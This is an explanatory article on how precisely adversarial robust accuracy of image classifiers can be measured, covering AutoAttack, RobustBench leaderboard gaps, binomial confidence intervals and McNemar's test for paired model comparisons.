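# How small a difference in adversarial robust accuracy can be measured: test-set size, attack restarts and leaderboard ranks

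## How robust accuracy is measured and where its errors come from

An image classifier is a program, nowadays a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as airplane, cat or truck. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters a picture to fool it. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network choose the wrong class. Robust accuracy is the usual measure of how well a network withstands such changes. Public leaderboards rank networks by robust accuracy to two decimals, and neighbouring entries often differ by less than one percentage point (a "point" from here on). Whether a gap that small is meaningful depends on how robust accuracy is measured.

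### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image as a second image that is within a distance ε of the first, has valid colour values, and is put in a wrong class by the classifier. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Most work measures distance by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. This means the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values in a picture at the same time, each by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

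Robust accuracy, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it, is the fraction of images on which the classifier predicts the correct class under all perturbations within the budget. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ,

R = (1/n) × (number of i such that f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε).

The budget includes a change of zero, so an image that the network misclassifies without any change counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds ordinary ("clean") accuracy.

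An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try them all, and the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks. Researchers instead attack the model by searching for one perturbation that makes it misclassify the image. If the search succeeds, the image is certainly not robust. If it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. The images that survive an attack therefore include every robust image plus an unknown number of others, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true share, and the overestimate is the difference between them.

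Other methods prove that no adversarial example exists for a given image, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a network that was not trained with such a proof in mind, this bound is often far too low to be useful in a ranking. Occasionally a lower bound comes close to the upper bound that an attack gives. Croce and Hein attacked a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and measured 93.96%. The true value lies between these two figures, which differ by 64 images out of 10,000. The leading CIFAR-10 networks have no comparable lower bound.

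A change within the budget can also alter an image's true class, which the definition does not allow for. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. On that estimate, a classifier with human judgement would score about 90%.

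### Projected gradient descent and restarts

Most attacks descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the correct answer. The attack begins at the original image plus a little random noise. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each colour value the direction that would raise the loss, and moves every value a small fixed step in that direction. Any value that has left the budget goes back to the nearest permitted one; this is the projection. Then the cycle repeats, typically between ten and a few hundred times. In the notation of Bartoldson and colleagues, with step size α,

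δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y))), where δ₀ is random.

In training, with an attack step size of α = 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a colour value can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps.

Where such a climb ends depends on where it began, since the loss has many local peaks and only some of them lie in a wrong class. Attacks therefore start from a random point and may use restarts, which are further attempts on the same image from new random points. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that shows the usual arrangement. An outer loop draws fresh uniform noise for each restart, an inner loop takes all the steps, and the program keeps the perturbation with the highest loss across all restarts. The image counts as broken if any attempt succeeds, so adding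 restarts to those already made can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. An attack run is one complete execution of an attack on all the images with one random seed, however many restarts it contains.

PGD can also fail for reasons that better starting points don't fix. Croce and Hein blame the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is so near 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. They demonstrate this on a published network by dividing its output scores by a constant, which makes PGD work much better without changing any of the network's decisions. Even an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss measured this network's robust accuracy at 79.67%, while a combination of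 attacks brought it down to 40.22%.

### AutoAttack's four stages

AutoAttack, now the standard test, has four stages. The first two use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The first stage uses the cross-entropy loss, and the second uses the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), which divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class by the spread of the scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third stage, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. All settings are fixed in advance rather than tuned to the network under test.

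Croce and Hein ran each stage separately on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which shows what the combination adds. Two of their networks, one from Carmon and colleagues (2019) and one from Zhang and Xu (2020), make the contrast clear:

| Stage | Effort per image | Robust accuracy, Carmon network | Robust accuracy, Zhang–Xu network |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 iterations | 61.74% | 71.40% |
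| APGD, targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | 59.54% | 37.54% |
| FAB, targeted | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | 60.12% | 38.99% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 66.63% | 66.88% |
| All four together | | 59.53% | 36.45% |
| Figure in the original paper | | 62.5% | 68.7% |

The second stage breaks all but one of the images that the four stages together break on the Carmon network, whereas on the Zhang–Xu network the other three stages break 109 more. In leaderboard evaluations, the stages run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. This saves a lot of computation and does not change how images are counted, because an image counts as lost once any stage breaks it.

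Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 points. Some published overestimates were therefore far too large to be due to chance. In the exception, the original paper reported 52.81% after 180 restarts of a PGD variant, while AutoAttack gave 52.84%. So although AutoAttack is a strong attack, its result is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

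Robust accuracies measured with different attacks should not be ranked together. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack, which they used to measure robustness with less compute, tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack on the same networks. On 10,000 test images, that is about a hundred images, which is more than the difference between many pairs of competing models.

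### RobustBench and its leading entries

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while classifying. Networks that break these rules often make attacks fail without being any harder to fool. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the evaluation attacks all 10,000 test images. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too much computation, so the organisers use a fixed random sample of 5,000. One image therefore changes the measured robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on the CIFAR leaderboards and 0.02 on the ImageNet one.

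In 2021 the top three CIFAR-10 entries had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%, or 6,656, 6,587 and 6,458 of the 10,000 test images. The first network led the second by 69 images, and the second led the third by 129. These were the lowest figures known for each network at the time, and the networks' developers had obtained them by adding another attack, MultiTargeted, to AutoAttack. AutoAttack alone gave 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64%, so MultiTargeted fooled the first network on two more images, the second on one more and the third on six more. The order stayed the same, but the second network's lead over the third grew from 124 images to 129.

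Robust accuracies on the leaderboard have since risen by about nine points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks there, the best at 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built that network in *MeanSparse* by taking the earlier record holder, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%, and adding a filter that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The gain is 157 test images. Gaps lower on the leaderboard are much smaller. The same filter brings a network of the WideResNet family to 71.41%, ahead of a more elaborate design at 71.07%, and Amini and colleagues remark on the simpler architecture's advantage, which amounts to 34 images. The more elaborate design had itself overtaken a plain WideResNet, at 70.69%, by 38 images.

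Two papers from 2026 report more than 76%, but neither figure can be ranked first on the leaderboard without qualification. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% for the Bartoldson network with a new final layer. Because that layer obstructs ordinary gradient attacks, the paper uses a specially built protocol. The unmodified network scores 74.1% under this protocol instead of 73.71%, so the protocol alone may account for a few tenths of a point.

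Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report 76.11% on 9,000 test images for a much smaller network that adds random noise to every input. RobustBench's rules exclude such networks. The same kind of network without their additions scores 46.99%. The 29-point gain calls for caution because when Croce and Hein re-evaluated nine published results for randomised defences, all nine fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. Ye and colleagues did attack the complete system, averaging gradients over repeated noise draws, but they used only two of AutoAttack's four stages. They also found that an earlier form of their network, without its final image filter, lost accuracy as the attacker averaged over more draws, which suggests that the weaker attacks had overestimated its robustness. The filtered version held up better over the range they tried.

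### Four questions in one number

Suppose the network is fixed. Let m be the score from one attack run, M the average score over many runs of the same attack, R_S the true robust accuracy on the evaluation set S, and R the true robust accuracy over all images of the kind from which S comes. Then

m − R = (m − M) + (M − R_S) + (R_S − R).

A robust accuracy score has three sources of error. The first is which images the evaluation set happens to contain. For a score of 66.56% on 10,000 images, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is about 0.47 percentage points. The second is the attack's random choices, which moved AutoAttack's score by no more than about 0.02 points in a four-seed test by Croce and colleagues. The third is the adversarial examples that the attack misses on average, which can only make a network look more robust than it is. The network's true robust accuracy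 also changes when the same recipe is trained again. Over three training runs of a standard method, Ye and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.35 points.

Amini and colleagues consider significance tests unnecessary for their results because their filter is added to an already trained network, so there is no training randomness, and because AutoAttack's scores hardly vary. These reasons are fair when comparing one network with and without the filter, but they address only the randomness in training and in the attack. They don't show whether the gain would hold on other images or how many adversarial examples the attack missed. The second question is more awkward because Amini and colleagues themselves say the filter masks gradients. An attack they designed with the filter in mind lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and most of the gain remained. They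 ran that attack on a small network, a ResNet-18, and not on the record holder.

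## The sampling error of a single robust-accuracy figure

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. This share would have been slightly different if the makers of CIFAR-10 had collected 10,000 other pictures of the same kind, and that variation is called sampling error. Because each image has only two possible outcomes, the robust accuracy and the number of images are enough to estimate the sampling error.

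### The standard error and its table

Suppose the images are independent draws from a large stock of pictures, and let p be the share of the stock that would survive the attack. Write Xᵢ = 1 if image i survives and Xᵢ = 0 if it does not. With probability p, Xᵢ lies 1 − p above its mean, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below. Its variance is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of survivors has variance np(1 − p). The score is this number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

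SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since p is unknown, the formula uses the measured score instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for language-model tests in which every answer is either right or wrong, and recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If someone drew many evaluation sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain p.

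| Images | Standard error, score of 70% or 30% | 95% half-width, score of 70% or 30% | 95% half-width, score of 50% | 95% half-width, score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.58 | 8.98 | 9.80 | 5.88 |
| 512 | 2.03 | 3.97 | 4.33 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.84 | 3.10 | 1.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Errors are in percentage points. Scores of 70% and 30% share a column because p(1 − p) is 0.21 for both. RobustBench uses the last two sizes for its ImageNet and CIFAR evaluations. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports robust accuracy on 512 images.

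The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scores 75.28%, with a standard error of 0.43 points, or 43 images, and a 95% interval from 74.4% to 76.1%. This interval applies to a single score, not to the difference between two networks' scores, because networks tested on the same images share much of their sampling error.

The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images. At 70% robust accuracy, reducing the half-width from 0.90 to 0.45 points would take 40,000 images, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 807,000. Cutting the evaluation set from 10,000 images to 1,000 saves 90% of the computation but makes the error about 3.2 times as large.

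### Few images, or scores near 0 and 100%

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which approximates the number of survivors poorly when there are few survivors or few broken images. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers should not use intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies this approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval based on the CLT contained it only 92.5% of the time.

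That figure is an average over all accuracies, and accuracies near 0% or 100% account for much of the shortfall. Exact binomial probabilities show that, with 100 images, the normal interval contains the true robust accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should, when that accuracy is 70%, but only 87% of the time when it is 2%. Bowyer and colleagues' warning therefore matters most for weak defences tested on small samples, and much less for a score of 70%, even on 100 images.

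Their preferred remedies include the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The normal interval computes the standard error from the measured score, which may itself be far off. Wilson's method instead tries out every possible true value θ, computes the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if the measured score p̂ lies within z = 1.96 of those standard errors:

(p̂ − θ)² ≤ z² θ(1 − θ)/n.

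This is a quadratic inequality in θ, and its solutions form an interval with

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n),

half-width = z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

The centre of the Wilson interval is the score after adding about two surviving and two broken images to the data, so it is slightly closer to 50% than the original score. In the 2% example above, the interval contains the true robust accuracy about 95% of the time.

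| Survivors | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 30 of 100 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 70 of 100 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| 7,000 of 10,000 | 69.1% to 70.9% | 69.1% to 70.9% |

If none of 100 test images survives the attack, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the accuracy is known exactly. If two survive, the interval includes negative accuracies. With 10,000 images and the scores of leading networks, the choice of interval method changes the limits by about 0.01 percentage points.

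A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy is. It is somewhat wider than Wilson's interval, which is why Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports Clopper–Pearson intervals for the accuracies of many CIFAR and ImageNet image classifiers. Both the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are available in standard software, including the library for comparing language models that Chandrahas (2026) presents in *evalci*.

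### The rule of three

When an attack breaks every image it tries, the rule of three gives an upper limit on robust accuracy that can be calculated by hand. If a share q of all images would survive the attack, the chance of seeing no survivors among n images is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Finding no survivors among 100 images is therefore compatible with a robust accuracy of up to about 3%, and finding none among 10,000 with up to about 0.03%. The Wilson limit of 3.7% in the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the rule of three allows 5% on one side.

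The rule also works the other way round. If an attack fails on all of 100 correctly classified images, up to 3% of such images might still fall to the same attack. Medical researchers use the rule this way for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises reviewers to check any report of zero events for how thorough the detection methods were, and for how many patients the study followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, not for the thoroughness of detection, which for a classifier means the strength of the attack.

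### These images, or images of this kind

The derivation assumed that the evaluation set is a sample from a larger population of images. Statisticians disagree about when to make this assumption. For a full CIFAR-10 evaluation at 70%, the sampling error is 0.46 points if the claim is about images of that kind in general, but zero if it is only about the 10,000 test images.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the best case for a sampling error of zero in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*. Someone with data on all 50 American states can compute the average difference between two groups of states exactly, so the standard error should be zero. Abadie and colleagues object to researchers who report a sampling error out of habit, because those researchers change the question, without saying so, into one about an imaginary population of states. They allow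 some uncertainty when the question is causal, since each state either has a given law or lacks it, and nobody can observe the same state both ways. This exception has little force for classifiers, because a researcher can attack the network with and without a defence on every image.

Recent work on language models applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, notes that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in difficulty between problems are not sampling noise. *CleanScore* (2026) likewise treats an audit of every item as free of item-sampling error, though randomness in the model's output may remain. In a robustness test, the remaining noise comes from the attack's randomness, which is tiny for AutoAttack.

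The case for a non-zero error is older. In *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, Deming and Stephan (1941) accept that a census must be complete when the law requires a count of the people living in a country on a certain date. But they argue that for scientific generalisation and for decisions, even a complete census is only a sample, because its data describe the past and its users draw conclusions about the future. In *How does statistical analysis differ when analyzing the entire population* (2009), the statistician Andrew Gelman similarly suggests that someone with data on an entire set of legal cases treat them as a sample from a larger population that includes future cases. Miller assumes a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions for a related reason, which is that a test is meant to measure an underlying skill.

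Another argument, specific to machine learning, is that developers keep test images out of training to learn how a network handles images it has not seen. If only the 10,000 test images mattered, a developer could train on them without doing anything wrong.

The binomial formula gives a best guess at the sampling error, because nobody drew the images at random from a well-defined population. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. Their programming benchmark consists of the most recent public problems on one website, and they call the wider population an idealisation. Anyone who wants to generalise beyond the tested images still faces sampling error, but its true size is harder to know.

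Which error to report should depend on the wording of the claim. The statement that a network withstood AutoAttack on 7,528 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is a count, so it needs no sampling interval. An interval is needed for the claim that a training method makes networks more robust, because that claim is about images in general. Papers that introduce defences are usually meant to support the general claim, so for them the 0.46 points are the relevant figure. Ye draws much the same distinction between reporting performance on a published benchmark, which concerns the fixed problems, and asking what a training method does to a model's abilities, which usually concerns the wider population.

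Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of mixing the two questions. They ran language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and pooled each model's 495 results into one binomial interval. The interval was too narrow by a factor of about two for conclusions about new problems, because repeated runs on a problem mostly agree and add little information. But it was too wide by about the same factor for conclusions about the 99 fixed problems, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as noise. Similarly, pooling five AutoAttack runs on CIFAR-10 as if they were 50,000 images would shrink the half-width at 70% from 0.90 to 0.40 points, even though it adds no new images.

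The arithmetic behind this is short. Let qᵢ be the chance that image i survives one attack run. Then

p(1 − p) = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + variance of the qᵢ.

The average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) measures the attack's randomness, and the variance of the qᵢ measures how much images differ from one another. If half the images always survive and half never do, the attack contributes no variance, and all the binomial variance comes from differences between images. AutoAttack is close to this extreme, so nearly all of the 0.46 points comes from which images are in the test set.

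### A subset of a fixed test set

Someone who attacks only n of the N images in a test set has a sampling error even if the claim concerns those N images alone. For a subset drawn at random without replacement, with P the score on the whole test set, the standard error is

SE = √(P(1 − P)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The second factor is the finite-population correction. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, uses it in the same form. It is close to 1 for a small subset and exactly 0 at n = N, where the subset includes every image. At a score of 70%, 1,000 random images estimate the full 10,000-image score to within 2.69 points, compared with 2.84 without the correction. For 5,000 images, the correction reduces this half-width from 1.27 to 0.90. RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images are a tenth of the validation set, so the half-width falls only from 1.27 to 1.21.

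The correction does not apply to claims about images in general. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the uncertainty in such claims into two parts, one from seeing only a subset and one from the full set being a sample itself. For robust accuracy, the first part is 2.69 points (using 1,000 images to estimate accuracy on the 10,000) and the second is 0.90 points (using the 10,000 to estimate accuracy on the wider population). Their squares sum to the square of 2.84 points, the uncorrected figure for 1,000 images.

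The finite-population correction can be large on small benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much more a language model's score would vary if the same number of problems came from fewer sources, and checked the predictions against real results. Without the finite-population terms, the predictions were off by 13 to 35%. One part of the test drew 30 of only 40 available problem templates, far too large a share to treat the supply as infinite.

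### What the interval leaves out

The binomial formula assumes that outcomes on different images are independent. Near-duplicates violate this assumption, since an attack that succeeds on one will probably succeed on the other. If images come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the worst case, where every CIFAR-10 test image had one near-duplicate that always had the same outcome, the 10,000 images would be equivalent to 5,000 independent ones, and the half-width at 70% robust accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 1.27 points. If only 5% of the images belonged to such pairs, it would rise to 0.92, so duplicates have little effect unless they are common.

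In some language-model tests, results on different questions do depend on each other that strongly. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Qiu compared sets of 100 mathematics problems and found that the score's standard deviation was 9.2 points when the problems were variants of 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates.

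CIFAR-10's test set holds exactly 1,000 images of each class. This reduces the sampling error slightly, because chance cannot give the set too many images from an easy class such as trucks or a difficult one such as cats. If robust accuracy ranged evenly from 50% to 90% across the ten classes, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval would be 0.86 points instead of 0.90.

Unlike sampling error, the error from wrong labels doesn't shrink as the test set grows. A network that correctly recognises a mislabelled picture is marked wrong every time the test is run. If 50 of 10,000 labels were wrong, the score could be off by as much as 0.5 points, which is more than the standard error. Zhou and colleagues face a similar problem because the website that grades their programs may accept a faulty one, and their variance model has no term for such mistakes. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues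 suggested that attacks also create mislabelled pictures.

The interval also applies only to images from the same source as the test set. Photographs that were taken with other cameras, show other kinds of truck, or are cropped differently may be easier or harder to attack, and even a narrow interval around a CIFAR-10 score doesn't measure by how much.

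## Comparing two models on the same images

People often judge the difference between two leaderboard scores by drawing a 95% interval around each score and checking whether the intervals overlap. This check is far too strict when both models were tested on the same images, and it can miss a difference that the evidence strongly supports.

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) attacked seven CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench on the same 2,000 test images, using 50 iterations of APGD. Network A, published by Rice, Wong and Kolter in 2020, still classified 1,169 images correctly (58.45%). Network B, from the same year, classified 1,119 correctly (55.95%). The 95% intervals are 56.3% to 60.6% for A and 53.8% to 58.1% for B. They overlap, so a reader who relied on them would conclude that the 2.5-point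 gap could easily be chance.

That conclusion would be too hasty even if the networks had been tested on separate images. The variances of independent errors add up, so the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 1.56 points here. A gap of 3.1 points would then be significant at the 5% level, because two equally robust networks would show a gap at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Requiring that the intervals not overlap raises the threshold to 4.3 points.

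More seriously, the check does not account for both networks being tested on the same images. If the 2,000 images happen to include many difficult ones, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. Much of the sampling error in each score therefore cancels out in the difference. Finding out how much requires comparing the networks image by image.

### The two-by-two table and the paired standard error

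Each image falls into one of four groups, depending on which of the two networks survives the attack. For A and B the counts are:

| | B survives | B broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survives | 1,016 | 153 | 1,169 |
| A broken | 103 | 728 | 831 |
| Total | 1,119 | 881 | 2,000 |

These counts follow from the two scores and the share of images on which B survives and A does not, which Angioni and colleagues report as 5.15%. The networks have the same outcome on 1,744 images. The other 256 are the discordant images, on which exactly one network survives. They account for the whole gap, because only A survives on 153 of them and only B on 103, a difference of 50 images, or 2.5 points.

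Write Dᵢ = 1 if only A survives on image i, Dᵢ = −1 if only B survives, and Dᵢ = 0 if the outcomes agree. Let b and c be the numbers of images on which only A and only B survive. The gap between the scores is the mean of the Dᵢ,

δ = (b − c)/n.

The square of Dᵢ is 1 on every discordant image and 0 on every other, so its mean is the discordant share,

d = (b + c)/n.

A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which here is d − δ². The standard error of the gap is therefore

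SE = √((d − δ²)/n) ≈ √(d/n).

The approximation has little effect when the gap is small. In the example, d is 0.128 and δ² is 0.0006. The paired standard error is 0.80 points, about half the 1.56 points for separate images. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.9 to 4.1 points.

Miller gives the same quantity in a form that shows where the saving comes from:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B),

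where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the test items. With ρ = 0, pairing gains nothing. For A and B, ρ is 0.74, because images that are hard for one network are mostly hard for the other. Miller calls the reduction "free", since it takes no extra test items, only a different calculation.

### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant images. Suppose the two networks are equally robust on images of this kind. Then a discordant image is as likely to favour A as B, and b behaves like the number of heads in m = b + c tosses of a fair coin. That number has mean m/2 and standard deviation √m/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

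z = (b − m/2)/(√m/2) = (b − c)/√(b + c).

The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Many textbooks give the equivalent test, which compares z² = (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84. For A and B, z = 50/√256 = 3.1, and the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between equally robust networks, is about 0.002. The calculation for separate images gives a p-value of 0.11 from the same two scores.

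Since b is a whole number and the normal curve is continuous, some versions subtract 1 from the absolute difference |b − c| before squaring. This continuity correction matters little for hundreds of discordant images and a good deal for a dozen. With so few, it is better to drop the normal curve and add up the coin-toss probabilities directly. If c is the smaller of the two counts, the exact p-value is

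p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,c)] / 2ᵐ,

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The factor of 2 allows for a lead in either direction, and the result is capped at 1.

Suppose that, out of 100 images, one defence is the only one to withstand the attack on ten and the other is the only one to withstand it on two. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096 = 0.039. McNemar's chi-squared test gives 0.021 without the continuity correction, which overstates the evidence, and 0.043 with it. If one of the ten images had gone the other way, making the split nine to three, the exact p-value would be 0.15. With five or fewer discordant images, no result can reach the 5% level, because even a five-to-zero split gives 2/32, or 0.0625.

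Chandrahas's software library uses the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items and the corrected approximation otherwise. It also offers a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each Dᵢ and records how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Images with equal outcomes contribute zero whatever their sign, so when each result is either "survived" or "broken", trying every combination of signs is equivalent to the exact McNemar test.

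These calculations cannot correct for a weak attack. If the attack misses more adversarial examples for A than for B, the discordant images will favour A, and testing more images will only make the wrong conclusion seem more certain.

### The 2021 leaders

The top two CIFAR-10 entries of 2021 survived on 6,656 and 6,587 of the 10,000 test images. Their intervals, 65.6% to 67.5% and 64.9% to 66.8%, overlap widely. McNemar's test requires

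69/√(b + c) > 1.96,

and hence b + c < (69/1.96)² ≈ 1,239. The lead of 0.69 points is significant at the 5% level only if the two networks disagree on fewer than about 12.4% of the images.

The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues gives the two scores but not the number of discordant images, which could be anywhere from 69 to 6,757. It is 69 if the second network never survives where the first one fails. Then z is 8.3, and chance can't plausibly explain the lead. If the networks never fail on the same image, all 3,344 + 3,413 = 6,757 failures are on discordant images, and z is 0.84. Between these extremes, a split of 535 to 466 gives a p-value of 0.03, and a split of 785 to 716 gives 0.07. The two scores are the same in all these cases, so the leaderboard alone can't show whether first place was secure.

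The same arithmetic applies to the other close pairs that came up earlier:

| Robust accuracies | Gap in images | Significant if the discordant share is below | Largest share the scores allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.28% and 73.71% | 157 | 64.2% | 51.0% |
| 65.87% and 64.58% | 129 | 43.3% | 69.6% |
| 66.56% and 65.87% | 69 | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| 71.07% and 70.69% | 38 | 3.8% | 58.2% |
| 71.41% and 71.07% | 34 | 3.0% | 57.5% |

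The top pair is the current record holder and the network by Bartoldson and colleagues from which it was built. Their scores alone are enough to tell them apart, because the p-value would be 0.03 even if the two networks disagreed as much as those scores allow. They surely disagree much less, since they share nearly all their parts. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the gain, but the concern that the added filter masks gradients remains. The difference between second and third place in 2021 is nearly as clear. If those two networks failed independently, they would disagree on 45.4% of images, just above the limit of 43.3%, and any appreciable similarity would bring the share below it. In each of the last two pairs, the networks would have to fail on almost the same images for the gap to be distinguishable from sampling error.

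These are tests of single pairs. Someone who tests many pairs on a leaderboard needs a stricter threshold.

### How often robust networks disagree

Angioni and colleagues measured disagreement for a practical reason. A company that replaces an old network with a more robust one may find that some images which used to withstand attack no longer do. They call these images robustness negative flips, and count one whenever the attack fails against the old network and succeeds against the new one. The attack starts afresh on each network, so the definition matches the one needed here. If the new network gains δ and the share of negative flips is r, then the new network alone survives on a share r + δ, and

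d = 2r + δ.

They give both figures for ten upgrades. The discordant shares range from 10.8% to 14.3% and average 12.9%. Under McNemar's test with 2,000 images, seven of the ten upgrades are significant, all with gains of 2.5 points or more. The other three have gains of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90 points, with z between 0.3 and 1.1. Two networks may still differ when the test is not significant. For the 0.25-point gain, the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 1.7 points.

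The range of 10.8% to 14.3% is approximate. The ten upgrades are those with the most negative flips, out of 14 in which the new network was better in both clean and robust accuracy. Over all upgrades to a more robust network, negative flips ranged from roughly 2% to 6%. Each discordant share was measured on 2,000 images, so its margin of error is about 1.5 points either way. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack. The network by Carmon and colleagues scored 63.3% on these images, against 59.53% under AutoAttack on the full test set. Most images have the same outcome for both networks, so a missed adversarial example is more likely to create a discordant image than to remove one, and the shares would probably be somewhat lower under AutoAttack.

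To carry these figures over to networks with other scores, one needs a measure of agreement that allows for the scores themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences that compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Two networks with scores p_A and p_B that failed independently would disagree on a share

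d₀ = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A),

and kappa is κ = 1 − d/d₀. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. For the ten upgrades, κ lies between 0.71 and 0.77.

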